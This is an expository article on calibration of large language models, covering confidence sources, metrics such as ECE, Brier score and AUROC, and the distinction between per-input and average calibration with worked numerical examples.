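# Calibration of Large Language Models: Matching Confidence to Correctness, on One Input and on Average

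## Confidence, correctness and the ways of comparing them

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence in its claims matches how often those claims are right. A weather service is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days when it forecast a 70 percent chance of rain. A large language model is a program that learns from text to predict how a passage continues. Its claims are answers to questions, and about seven in ten of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 should be correct.

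Calibration is different from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

The setting needs only a little notation. An input x, usually a question, goes into the model and an answer comes out. The answer has a confidence c between 0 and 1, which a reader takes as the probability that the answer is correct. A grader then records the correctness z, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over a set of n inputs:

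- accuracy = (1/n) Σ zᵢ
- average confidence = (1/n) Σ cᵢ
- calibration gap = average confidence − accuracy

A positive gap means overconfidence, and a negative gap means underconfidence. Grading the answer is usually easier than choosing the confidence c, because a language model has several numbers that could serve as c.

### Where the confidence comes from

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. When a question has a fixed list of options, they can divide the probability of one option by the total probability of all the options.

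Token probabilities are available for every answer without a separate prompt. But they measure how likely a particular wording is, and a correct answer can be worded in many ways. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) describes a reading question whose correct answer is "devoted". The model gave that word a probability of 0.04 and the near-synonym "dedicated" 0.94. Program code has the opposite problem, since a line can look very plausible and still be broken. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of thousands of line completions, in which only 52 percent of those with an average token probability above 0.9 passed.

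Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. A typical prompt requests a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. Other prompts use a percentage or a scale of phrases from "very low" to "very high". One of the methods in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) is a hybrid called P(True), in which the researcher asks the model whether a given answer is correct and reads off the probability of the token "true". Users of many deployed systems can get only the stated number, because they have no access to the internal probabilities.

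The remaining common source of confidence scores is agreement among repeated samples. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. If seven of ten runs give "Canberra", the agreement for "Canberra" is 0.7. Measuring agreement among free-text answers requires deciding which differently worded answers count as the same. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, drew five responses per question and used a second language model to group those with the same meaning.

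Agreement can mislead because a model can make the same mistake every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and drew three extra samples for each question. All three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and in two of the other's eight. These counts are small, but they show that the problem occurs on ordinary questions.

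The three numbers can differ. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" in all ten runs. The agreement is 1, but the model might state a confidence of 0.8, and the token probability of "Sydney" might be 0.5 because half of the probability went to replies that begin with "The capital is". Each number measures a property of the model, but none is by definition the probability that the answer is correct.

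The method of reading a model's confidence can greatly change a calibration result, even when everything else stays fixed. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label the same, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The study covered 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets. After the bare question, the average was below accuracy in 18 of them, which made the models look underconfident. After the original prompt, it was above accuracy in all 20, which made them look overconfident. In 8 of the 20, the change also reversed whether token probability or stated confidence looked better calibrated. A calibration result therefore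 describes a model together with the method used to read its confidence, and comparisons between models are hard to interpret when they mix methods.

Zhang and colleagues measured how closely stated confidence follows option probabilities from one question to the next, in 30 models and eight classification tasks. The average correlation was 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. They attribute the low correlation partly to compression. Models with extra training in following instructions often put nearly all their probability on one option and also state high confidence almost every time, which leaves little variation to correlate.

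*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) provides some contrary evidence, though only for one model. It reports an average correlation of 0.89 between the two sources for Qwen3-32B on four datasets. Its method replaces the single number the model writes with an average over the digits it could have written, weighted by their probabilities. This average keeps information that a single "90" discards, so the weak correlation elsewhere may come partly from coarse reporting.

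### Three criteria, and the weather

The modern concept owes a lot to meteorology. By the 1970s American forecasters routinely announced probabilities of rain, and a 1977 study by Murphy and Winkler found that experienced ones were, on the whole, well calibrated. In 1982 the statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gave the formulation that later authors keep returning to: if a forecaster says "30 percent" on many occasions, the event should happen on 30 percent of them in the long run, and likewise for every other number. With c and z in place of forecasts and rain, this is conditional calibration:

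P(z = 1 | c = p) = p, for every p that the model uses.

Dawid recognized that calibration alone does not make a forecast good, and he treated it as a minimal requirement. For example, a forecaster who looks up how often it rains in Denver and gives that frequency as the chance of rain every day is calibrated.

He also considered a coarser comparison, between the average forecast over some test set of days and the share of those days on which the event occurred. Carried over to language models, this is average calibration:

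(1/n) Σ cᵢ = (1/n) Σ zᵢ, or in other words a calibration gap of zero.

Average calibration is measured over a particular set of cases, and the result can change with the set. Dawid required that the choice of days not depend on the outcome. Otherwise, someone could select only the dry days afterwards and make a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident about rain.

The strictest criterion, per-input calibration, requires c = μ(x) for every input x, where μ(x) is the expected accuracy on x, the probability that an answer sampled from the model for x is correct. Dawid did not require this of weather forecasts, because each day happens only once and he doubted that a "true" probability of rain for a single day meant much. A language model, however, can answer the same question many times, so researchers can estimate μ(x). Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make it the target of calibration in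 *On Calibration of Large Language Models*.

In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks of the time typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-way classification. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported that newer networks were no longer well calibrated. They compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

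Guo and colleagues suggest that training can make a network overconfident. Training rewards the network for putting high probability on the right label. Once it classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still improve its training score by raising its confidence in those answers, and larger networks have more capacity to do so. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have proved that this is the cause.

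Jiang and colleagues tested three language models of that period, T5, BART and GPT-2, on question answering and found them poorly calibrated. In one example, T5 had four options for the process that produces oxygen and sugar. It put nearly all its probability on respiration, but the correct answer was photosynthesis.

Measuring calibration has not become routine since then. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The GPT-4 report did include calibration results.

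### Ten questions worked through

Suppose a model answers ten quiz questions with the following results. The last column shows the squared difference between confidence and correctness, which is used to calculate the Brier score.

| Question | Confidence c | Correctness z | (c − z)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
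| 6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

Five answers are right, so accuracy is 0.5. The confidences add up to 5.5, so average confidence is 0.55 and the calibration gap is +0.05. Judged by the gap alone, this model is slightly overconfident.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, looks more closely. It sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences with the bin sizes as weights:

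ECE = Σ (|B|/n) · |acc(B) − conf(B)|, where the sum runs over the bins B, |B| is the number of answers in bin B, and acc(B) and conf(B) are their accuracy and average confidence.

With two bins split at 0.5, questions 1 to 5 form the upper bin. Average confidence there is 0.8 and accuracy is 0.6, a difference of 0.2. Questions 6 to 10 form the lower bin, with average confidence 0.3 and accuracy 0.4, a difference of 0.1. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, three times the calibration gap. The model is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one, so the two errors mostly cancel when averaged over all ten questions.

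A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal. One of the two bars here, at confidence 0.3, reaches 0.4, which is above the diagonal and means underconfidence. The other, at confidence 0.8, reaches only 0.6, which is below the diagonal and means overconfidence. As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram does not show how many answers each bar represents, so a bar far from the diagonal may be based on only a few.

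The choice of bins greatly affects ECE in an example this small. With a single bin, ECE equals the absolute calibration gap, 0.05. With a separate bin for each distinct confidence value, it rises to 0.27, mostly because a bin with one answer can only have an accuracy of 0 or 1. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this sensitivity among the main defects of ECE. It matters less with more data. Kim and Kang had between 734 and 1,155 questions in each combination, and changing how they estimated ECE moved their comparison of token and stated confidence by only 0.005 to 0.027.

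The Brier score needs no bins at all. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

The last column of the table adds up to 2.15, so the score is 0.215. A perfect score is 0, and a model that gave a confidence of 0.5 every time would get 0.25.

### Discrimination

A reader deciding which answers to double-check needs to know whether the wrong answers have lower confidence than the right ones. This property is called discrimination, and the usual measure of it is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

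AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻), where c⁺ is the confidence of a randomly chosen correct answer and c⁻ is the confidence of a randomly chosen wrong one.

In the quiz, the correct answers have confidences 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and the wrong ones have 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Of the 25 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, the correct answer has the higher confidence in 18 and ties in two. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is 19/25 = 0.76, compared with an average of 0.5 for confidences assigned at random.

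AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the model halved every confidence in the table, its average confidence would drop to 0.275 and it would look badly underconfident, but AUROC would stay at 0.76. AUROC can therefore help diagnose how a score has changed. When Kim and Kang changed the text in front of the answers, the average AUROC of the token score rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Rescaling alone could not have caused this rise, so the new context must have changed the order of the answers.

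The source of confidence that best separates correct from incorrect answers seems to depend on the questions. In the trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among three samples. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds the reverse order on GPQA, a much harder set of science questions, using a related measure. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, and stated confidence had 0.21. That comparison uses 50 questions and has wide error margins, so it would be rash to generalize from either result.

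### Why the choice of score matters

Suppose a second model gives the same ten answers but, like the lazy forecaster from Denver, attaches the same confidence to each. That confidence is 0.5, its overall accuracy. All ten answers fall into one bin with average confidence 0.5 and accuracy 0.5, so the calibration gap and the ECE are both zero, however many bins the grader uses. By these measures the second model beats the first, which had an ECE of 0.15. But its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. The first model has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.215 compared with 0.25.

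The Brier score behaves this way because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that nobody can expect to do better by reporting something other than the true probability. The proof takes one line. Say an answer has probability q of being correct and the model reports c. The expected penalty is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report c, and (c − q)² is smallest when c = q. For an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right, a report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21. Reporting 1 raises the expected penalty to 0.30, and reporting 0.5 raises it to 0.25.

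ECE has no such guarantee, and it can give a forecaster who reports every probability correctly a worse score than one who doesn't. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) uses n events whose true probabilities are 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. If forecasts are grouped by their exact value, a forecaster who reports these probabilities has one event in each group, and the measured error averages about one third however large n becomes. Someone who says "one half" for every event gets an error close to zero. Wider bins would reduce the truthful forecaster's error here, but they also hide errors that cancel within a bin.

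A forecaster who makes predictions one after another can also lower the measured ECE by giving deliberately false forecasts. A truthful forecaster will always show some error from chance alone, but *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes how a strategic one can remove it. If more than half of the events given 0.5 have happened, the forecaster can give 0.5 to later events that are certain not to happen, until the proportion falls to half. This can bring the measured ECE to zero.

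The Brier score has a drawback of its own, which is that it mixes calibration with other things. If one groups the answers by their exact confidence and writes a for overall accuracy, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = Σ (|B|/n)(conf(B) − acc(B))² − Σ (|B|/n)(acc(B) − a)² + a(1 − a)

In the quiz, the three parts combine as 0.115 − 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.215. The 0.115 is a penalty for miscalibration, and the 0.15 is a credit for sorting the answers into groups with different accuracies. The informative but miscalibrated model scores better because the credit outweighs the penalty. The 0.25 depends only on how many answers were right.

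That last part makes raw Brier scores hard to compare between models of different accuracy. In an example from Spiess and colleagues, about 72 percent of GPT-3.5's solutions to a set of programming problems passed the tests. A constant confidence of 0.72 would score 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20, and so beat the quiz model's 0.215 without any ability to tell correct code from incorrect. Spiess and colleagues correct for this with a skill score, the fraction by which a model improves on the constant forecast for its own accuracy. The quiz model's skill score is (0.25 − 0.215)/0.25 = 0.14, which is above the 0.05 that, according to Spiess and colleagues, the German weather service regards as the minimum for a good forecast.

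## Mathematical results on calibration for a single input

The strictest requirement on a model's confidence c is that it match correctness on every input. This can mean either that c = z, where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, or that c = μ(x), the model's expected accuracy on input x.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 70 percent of its runs. Under c = z, its confidence must be 1 in the correct runs and 0 in the others. Under c = μ(x), its confidence must be 0.7 in every run, including the incorrect ones.

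A system can satisfy c = z only if it correctly classifies every answer as true or false. The condition c = μ(x) allows uncertainty about a particular answer, but it still requires confidence to equal the exact success rate on each question.

### Response calibration and capability calibration

Yang and colleagues use a closely related distinction. Response calibration compares confidence with the correctness of one answer that the model has produced. Perfect response calibration, as they define it, is conditional calibration. Capability calibration compares confidence with μ(x). It is perfect when c = μ(x) on every question, so it is the same thing as per-input calibration. The usual Brier score, or response loss, measures response calibration. The capability loss puts μ(x) in place of z:

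capability loss = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − μ(xᵢ))²

Capability confidence can be estimated before the model starts its answer. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of language models that take audio as input, uses the same definition and describes capability calibration as predicting, before answering, whether the answer will be correct.

To decide whether to run a model several times, one needs μ(x), not z. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − μ(x))ᵏ. When μ(x) = 0.1, the first answer is probably wrong (z = 0), but the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts is above 99 percent. Substituting z = 0 for μ(x) in the formula would give a zero chance of success for any k.

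Yang and colleagues tested this on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. For the open model Qwen3-8B, they predicted the success rates from the correctness of one sampled answer, and the mean squared error rose from 0.054 for one attempt to 0.154 for 64. A small estimator trained to predict μ(x) from the question had errors of 0.047 and 0.013, respectively. The estimator was less consistently better on the harder AIME problems, where its error was higher at four attempts (0.139 against 0.099) but lower at 64 (0.299 against 0.417).

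### How the two losses are related

Fix one question with expected accuracy μ, and suppose that the confidence c does not depend on which answer comes out. By the identity that showed the Brier score to be proper, the expected response loss is

(c − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

The term (c − μ)² is the capability loss on this question. The term μ(1 − μ) is the variance of correctness, which measures how much z varies from run to run. Averaging over all the questions gives the theorem that Yang and colleagues prove:

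capability loss = expected response loss − (1/n) Σ μ(xᵢ)(1 − μ(xᵢ)).

For the question that the model solves 70 percent of the time, the expected response loss is (c − 0.7)² + 0.21 and the capability loss is (c − 0.7)².

| Confidence c | Expected response loss | Capability loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The two columns differ by 0.21 in every row. Response loss therefore penalizes even a perfect estimate of μ whenever the model's answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

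### Do the two losses have different optima?

Yang and colleagues also state a theorem that the best confidence is z under response loss and μ(x) under capability loss. They prove it by differentiating each loss with respect to each cᵢ and setting the result to zero. The algebra is correct, but the table seems to contradict the theorem, because both columns are lowest at c = 0.7.

The two losses have different optima because the theorem gives their estimators different information, allowing the confidence under response loss to depend on z itself. An estimator given only the question must output one number before the model draws its answer. That number cannot change the 0.21, so 0.7 is optimal under either loss. The definition of response calibration also does not require c = z. If μ(x) = 0.7 on every question, a constant confidence of 0.7 satisfies P(z = 1 | c = p) = p.

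Different confidences minimize the two losses once the estimator can see the answer. Suppose the model answers "Canberra" in seven runs out of ten and "Sydney" in the other three, and a checker gives 0.9 to "Canberra" and 0.2 to "Sydney". The checker's expected response loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.019, far below the 0.21 of a constant 0.7. Its expected loss against μ = 0.7 is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.103, while the constant's loss is zero. The simple decomposition fails here because c varies with z, which adds a term of −2 Cov(c, z) to the response loss. That term is −0.294, and 0.103 + 0.21 − 0.294 = 0.019.

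The checker is the better choice for a reader deciding whether to believe a single answer. Yang and colleagues agree that response calibration suits that purpose, and they recommend capability calibration for predicting what a model can do.

Yang and colleagues also checked how often the choice of loss changes which method looks best. They compared three methods that see only the question, using 21 combinations of model and question set. For response loss, they drew one answer per question and repeated the draw 100,000 times. The two losses could give different winners in six of the 21 combinations. For gpt-oss-20b, one of the models, an alternative winner appeared in at least 5 percent of the draws on only two question sets, MATH-500 (12.3 percent) and AIME (6.0 percent). Yang and colleagues attributed the disagreements to noise in the single sampled answers. The decomposition predicts this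 because the variance term is the same for all methods that see only the question, so the choice of loss cannot change their expected ranking.

### Why one graded answer per question is not enough

Suppose model A answers every question correctly with probability 0.7, while model B always answers a fixed 70 percent of the questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong. Someone who draws questions at random and grades one answer to each will see about 70 percent correct for both models, with no pattern to distinguish them. Yet a constant confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated on each input for model A, while for model B it is off by 0.3 on the questions it gets right and by 0.7 on those it gets wrong.

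Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, proved a general result of this kind for forecasts of a numerical quantity. They assume that no input repeats and that the forecaster always makes the same forecast for the same input. For any test that uses a finite data set and accepts the forecaster with some probability, there is another possible distribution of outcomes under which the forecaster is badly miscalibrated on individual inputs and the test accepts it at least as often. No training method can therefore guarantee per-input calibration in this setting, because the guarantee would serve as a test.

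Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by randomizing the forecast, though they note that per-input calibration then means something weaker. With a language model, a more direct way is to ask the same question again. Two answers per question are enough to distinguish the two imaginary models. Model B's two answers are always both right or both wrong, while model A's are only 58 percent of the time, since 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

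If a researcher draws k independent answers to a question, the share of correct answers estimates μ(x) with a standard error of √(μ(1 − μ)/k). At μ = 0.7, 100 answers give a standard error of about 0.046, and a 95 percent interval extends about 0.09 to either side. This sample is large enough to reject a confidence of 0.9, but usually not a confidence of 0.75. With ten answers, the standard error is 0.145. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side takes about 385 answers in the worst case, μ = 0.5.

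Sampling error also inflates the measured capability loss. When k answers estimate μ, the expected value of the measured loss is

(c − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)/k.

With k = 1 this is the expected response loss, and as k grows it approaches the capability loss. So when confidence depends only on the question, the two losses differ only in the number of graded answers per question. At μ = 0.7 and k = 100, the excess over the capability loss is only 0.0021. Yang and colleagues give a correction that removes this excess on average, and they show that it doesn't change the ranking of methods because it subtracts the same amount from each.

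### Three models on seven question sets

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from three open models, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA Verified, which test factual knowledge; GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME, which test mathematics; and MMLU and GPQA, which are collections of exam questions. A single answer was a poor guide to μ(x). Among the TriviaQA questions where Olmo's single sampled answer was wrong, the estimates of μ(x) covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

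The experiment compared several ways of estimating μ(x):

- The model states, from the question alone, how likely it is to answer correctly.
- In a version of P(True), the model says whether it can answer the question, and the confidence is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".
- A linear probe, which is a small linear model, predicts μ(x) from the network's internal activations after it has processed the question. Yang and colleagues trained the probes on other questions from the same set.
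- Agreement is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one.

They also adjusted the stated confidence and P(True) by isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from raw confidence to actual accuracy on graded training questions. For comparison, they included a confidence drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The table shows capability losses averaged over the seven sets with equal weight. The row for a constant 0.5 follows from the random row, where the loss is always higher by 1/12, the variance of the uniform random confidence.

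| Method | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random confidence | 0.273 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| Stated confidence | 0.184 | 0.238 | 0.085 |
| Stated, after isotonic regression | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.053 |
| P(True) | 0.150 | 0.294 | 0.194 |
| P(True), after isotonic regression | 0.099 | 0.087 | 0.072 |
| Linear probe | 0.073 | 0.078 | 0.073 |
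| Agreement among 20 answers | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.068 |

Yang and colleagues expect any useful method to beat the random confidence, but even a constant confidence of 0.5 does so on every question set. Olmo's stated confidence is barely better than the constant, and Qwen's is clearly worse. Only gpt-oss-20b could state a confidence that followed its own success rate at all closely without graded examples.

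The probes did best for the two smaller models, and they took less compute than generating a single token. But on GPQA, Qwen's probe had a loss of 0.157, worse than the 0.128 from always predicting 0.5, and its rank correlation with the estimated μ(x) was −0.008.

Capability loss can also be low because μ(x) is similar across questions. Isotonic regression cut the loss of Olmo's stated confidence on SimpleQA from 0.274 to 0.014. The rank correlation between confidence and μ(x) was about 0.1 before the adjustment and about 0.09 after it, so the adjusted confidence was still a poor guide to which questions Olmo could answer. SimpleQA is so hard for Olmo that μ(x) is near zero for most questions, so almost any method that learns to give low confidence will come close to per-input calibration.

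The random baseline also shows how far apart the two losses are in practice, because its expected capability loss equals 1/3 minus the average variance of correctness. For gpt-oss-20b on GSM8K, the baseline is 0.3195, so the average variance is only 0.014. For Qwen on GPQA, the baseline is 0.2113 and the average variance is 0.122, the highest of the 21 combinations and about half the maximum of 0.25. Grading a single answer loses little precision on questions that models nearly always get right or nearly always get wrong, but a good deal on questions they get right about half the time.

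### Models that always give the same answer

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its tokens, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most probable one. In principle it then gives the same answer every time, so μ(x) is either 0 or 1 and the condition c = μ(x) becomes c = z. A confidence of 0.7 fails this condition on every input, even if the person reporting it has good grounds for it. Yang and colleagues note that the two kinds of calibration coincide for deterministic models such as ordinary image classifiers.

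A deterministic model answering a question with a settled answer has a probability of being right strictly between 0 and 1 only relative to some information about the question. Suppose the model gets 70 of 100 history questions right, and an estimator cannot distinguish between them. The best confidence it can report is 0.7, though the model's success rate on each question is either 0 or 1. If the estimator is also given the information that a question asks for a date, and the model gets only 40 percent of the date questions right, the best confidence for that question drops to 0.4, although the model and the question have not changed.

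Loss can also come from both uncertainty about the question and randomness in the answer. Suppose an estimator cannot distinguish two equally likely questions, one with μ = 1 and one with μ = 0.4. It should report the average, 0.7, which gives an expected response loss of 0.21. Of this, 0.09 comes from the estimator's inability to distinguish the questions and 0.12 from variation in the model's answers.

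Yang and colleagues can reply that people usually run language models with some randomness, often because it improves the results, so μ(x) is a real frequency and not just a matter of information. But μ(x) then depends on the sampling settings. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.45 and a single wrong answer 0.55. With plain sampling, μ(x) is 0.45. If the model always takes the most probable answer, μ(x) is 0, even though the model's probabilities are the same. Any report of a measured μ(x) should therefore include the temperature and other sampling settings. Yang and colleagues used each developer's recommended settings.

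Randomness in the answers also does not help when a model keeps making the same mistake. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all 100 runs, the estimate of μ(x) is 0, so a calibrated confidence must also be near 0. An estimator needs some evidence that the answer is wrong to report that number, and the runs provide none. On such questions, achieving c = μ(x) is as hard as achieving c = z.

### Questions with several correct answers

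It is tempting to use the frequency of an answer as its probability of being correct. If p(a) is the probability that the model gives answer a, then

μ(x) = Σ p(a), where the sum runs over all the correct answers a.

If a question has exactly one correct answer, μ(x) is the frequency of that answer. But counting the answers does not show which one is correct. When an answer appears in 70 percent of the runs, μ(x) is 0.7 if that answer is correct and at most 0.3 if it is wrong.

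For example, the capability loss of gpt-oss-20b's agreement scores on TriviaQA rose from 0.127 with five samples to 0.138 with ten and 0.141 with twenty. With more samples, the agreement score estimates the frequency of the most common answer more precisely, but that frequency is a different quantity from μ(x) whenever the most common answer is wrong.

When a question has several correct answers, an answer's frequency can understate the probability that it is correct, even if the model makes few mistakes. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, compare two questions that a model answers correctly in 18 of 20 runs. One asks for the active ingredient in Tylenol, and all 18 correct runs give acetaminophen, so its frequency is 0.9. The other asks for an over-the-counter drug for a headache, and six runs give acetaminophen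 while twelve give ibuprofen. The expected accuracy is still about 0.9, and acetaminophen is certainly a correct answer, but its frequency is only 0.3.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect by building a set of 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six correct answers. The questions all follow the same templates, such as asking for one person who received a certain award between two given years. The table shows their results for LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

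| Correct answers per question | Accuracy | Agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.480 | 0.513 | 0.948 |
| 2 | 0.554 | 0.489 | 0.947 |
| 4 | 0.599 | 0.402 | 0.931 |
| 6 | 0.617 | 0.359 | 0.923 |

As the number of correct answers grows, accuracy rises and agreement falls. The calibration gap of the agreement score goes from +0.033 to −0.258, so the model looks slightly overconfident on questions with one correct answer and badly underconfident on questions with six. Agreement fell by 0.154 for this model but by only 0.056 for the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model has learned more of the correct answers and that its runs are spread over them. In support, they found that larger models assigned a probability above 0.1 to more distinct answers.

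Their remedy is to add up the token probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of counting how many agree. On single-answer questions, the sum had an AUROC of 0.805, about the same as the 0.802 for agreement. On a mixture of all four types, the sum had an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.753 for agreement. The gain is modest, and AUROC does not measure whether the sums match μ(x). The sum also includes any wrong answer to which the model assigns a high probability.

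Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that even without duplicate answers, how often a model gives an answer can differ from how likely that answer is to be correct. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, a model trained to continue text will answer "heads" about as often as people write it in such passages, which may have little to do with the coin. A model trained to be right should answer "heads" with a frequency of 1, even though that answer has only a 0.6 probability of being correct. If it answered "heads" in only 60 percent of runs, it would be correct just 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

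Wagner and Abend conclude that a model should state the probability as part of its answer, unless developers train a separate probability estimator. In principle, this avoids confusing how often a model says something with how likely it is to be true, but it does not make the stated number accurate. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, stated confidence hardly changed with the number of correct answers a question had. It exceeded accuracy by 0.468 on questions with one correct answer and by 0.306 on questions with six.

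## Mathematical results on average calibration over a set of inputs

Average calibration imposes a single equation, that the calibration gap over a whole set of questions Q is zero, whereas per-input calibration imposes a separate equation on every question. The gap is rarely exactly zero in a finite sample, so a looser version requires it to lie between −α and α for a chosen tolerance α. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) calls predictions that meet this looser condition accurate in expectation over the set. Medical statisticians apply the same criterion to models that predict a patient's risk of disease and call it mean calibration or calibration-in-the-large.

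Average calibration is easy to achieve on a set that someone has already graded. If the gap is g, subtracting g from every confidence makes it zero, provided that the results stay between 0 and 1. In the ten-question quiz the gap was +0.05, and lowering every confidence by 0.05 closes it. But the two-bin ECE stays at 0.15, because the error in the upper bin falls from 0.2 to 0.15 while the error in the lower bin grows from 0.1 to 0.15. The Brier score improves only from 0.215 to 0.2125. In general, the shift lowers it by exactly g²:

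(1/n) Σ (cᵢ − g − zᵢ)² = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)² − 2g·g + g² = Brier score − g².

For a similar reason, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, consider mean calibration irrelevant when researchers validate a risk model on data from the setting where they built it, because the average predicted risk there already matches the share of patients with the disease. Checking mean calibration is useful for patients from other settings, where a mismatch is common.

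### How the three criteria are ordered

Per-input calibration implies the other two criteria. If c = μ(x) on every input, then the expected value of each zᵢ is cᵢ, so the expected gap on any set Q is zero, as long as Q is chosen without looking at the outcomes. For example, Q could contain only chemistry questions, or only questions with confidence above 0.8.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 0.8 chance of rain for each of ten winter days in one city and 0.2 in another. It rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second, matching the forecasts. The mayor of the rainy city could complain that her sunny days had a forecast of 0.8, while sunny days in the other city had 0.2. But nobody could have picked out her two sunny days in advance, so the complaint doesn't reveal a fault in the forecasts.

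Conditional calibration also follows from per-input calibration. If every input with confidence p has expected accuracy p, then on average a share p of those answers is correct.

Conditional calibration in turn implies average calibration over the whole population of questions. Write P(c = p) for the share of answers with confidence p, and sum over all the levels p:

accuracy = Σ P(c = p) · P(z = 1 | c = p) = Σ P(c = p) · p = average confidence.

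The first step sorts the answers by confidence, and the second uses the definition of conditional calibration. The same calculation works for any set of confidence levels, such as all answers with confidence of at least 0.8.

*Nonparametric Assessment of the Calibration of Individualized Treatment Effects* describes a check of conditional calibration that relies on this fact and needs no bins. The method sorts the cases by predicted risk and keeps a running total of outcome minus prediction. For a calibrated model, the expected total is zero at every point. In the quiz, the total of z − c rises to +0.5 after the five least confident answers and ends at −0.5. Swings of that size are common with ten answers, but proportionally larger swings over a thousand answers would be good evidence of miscalibration.

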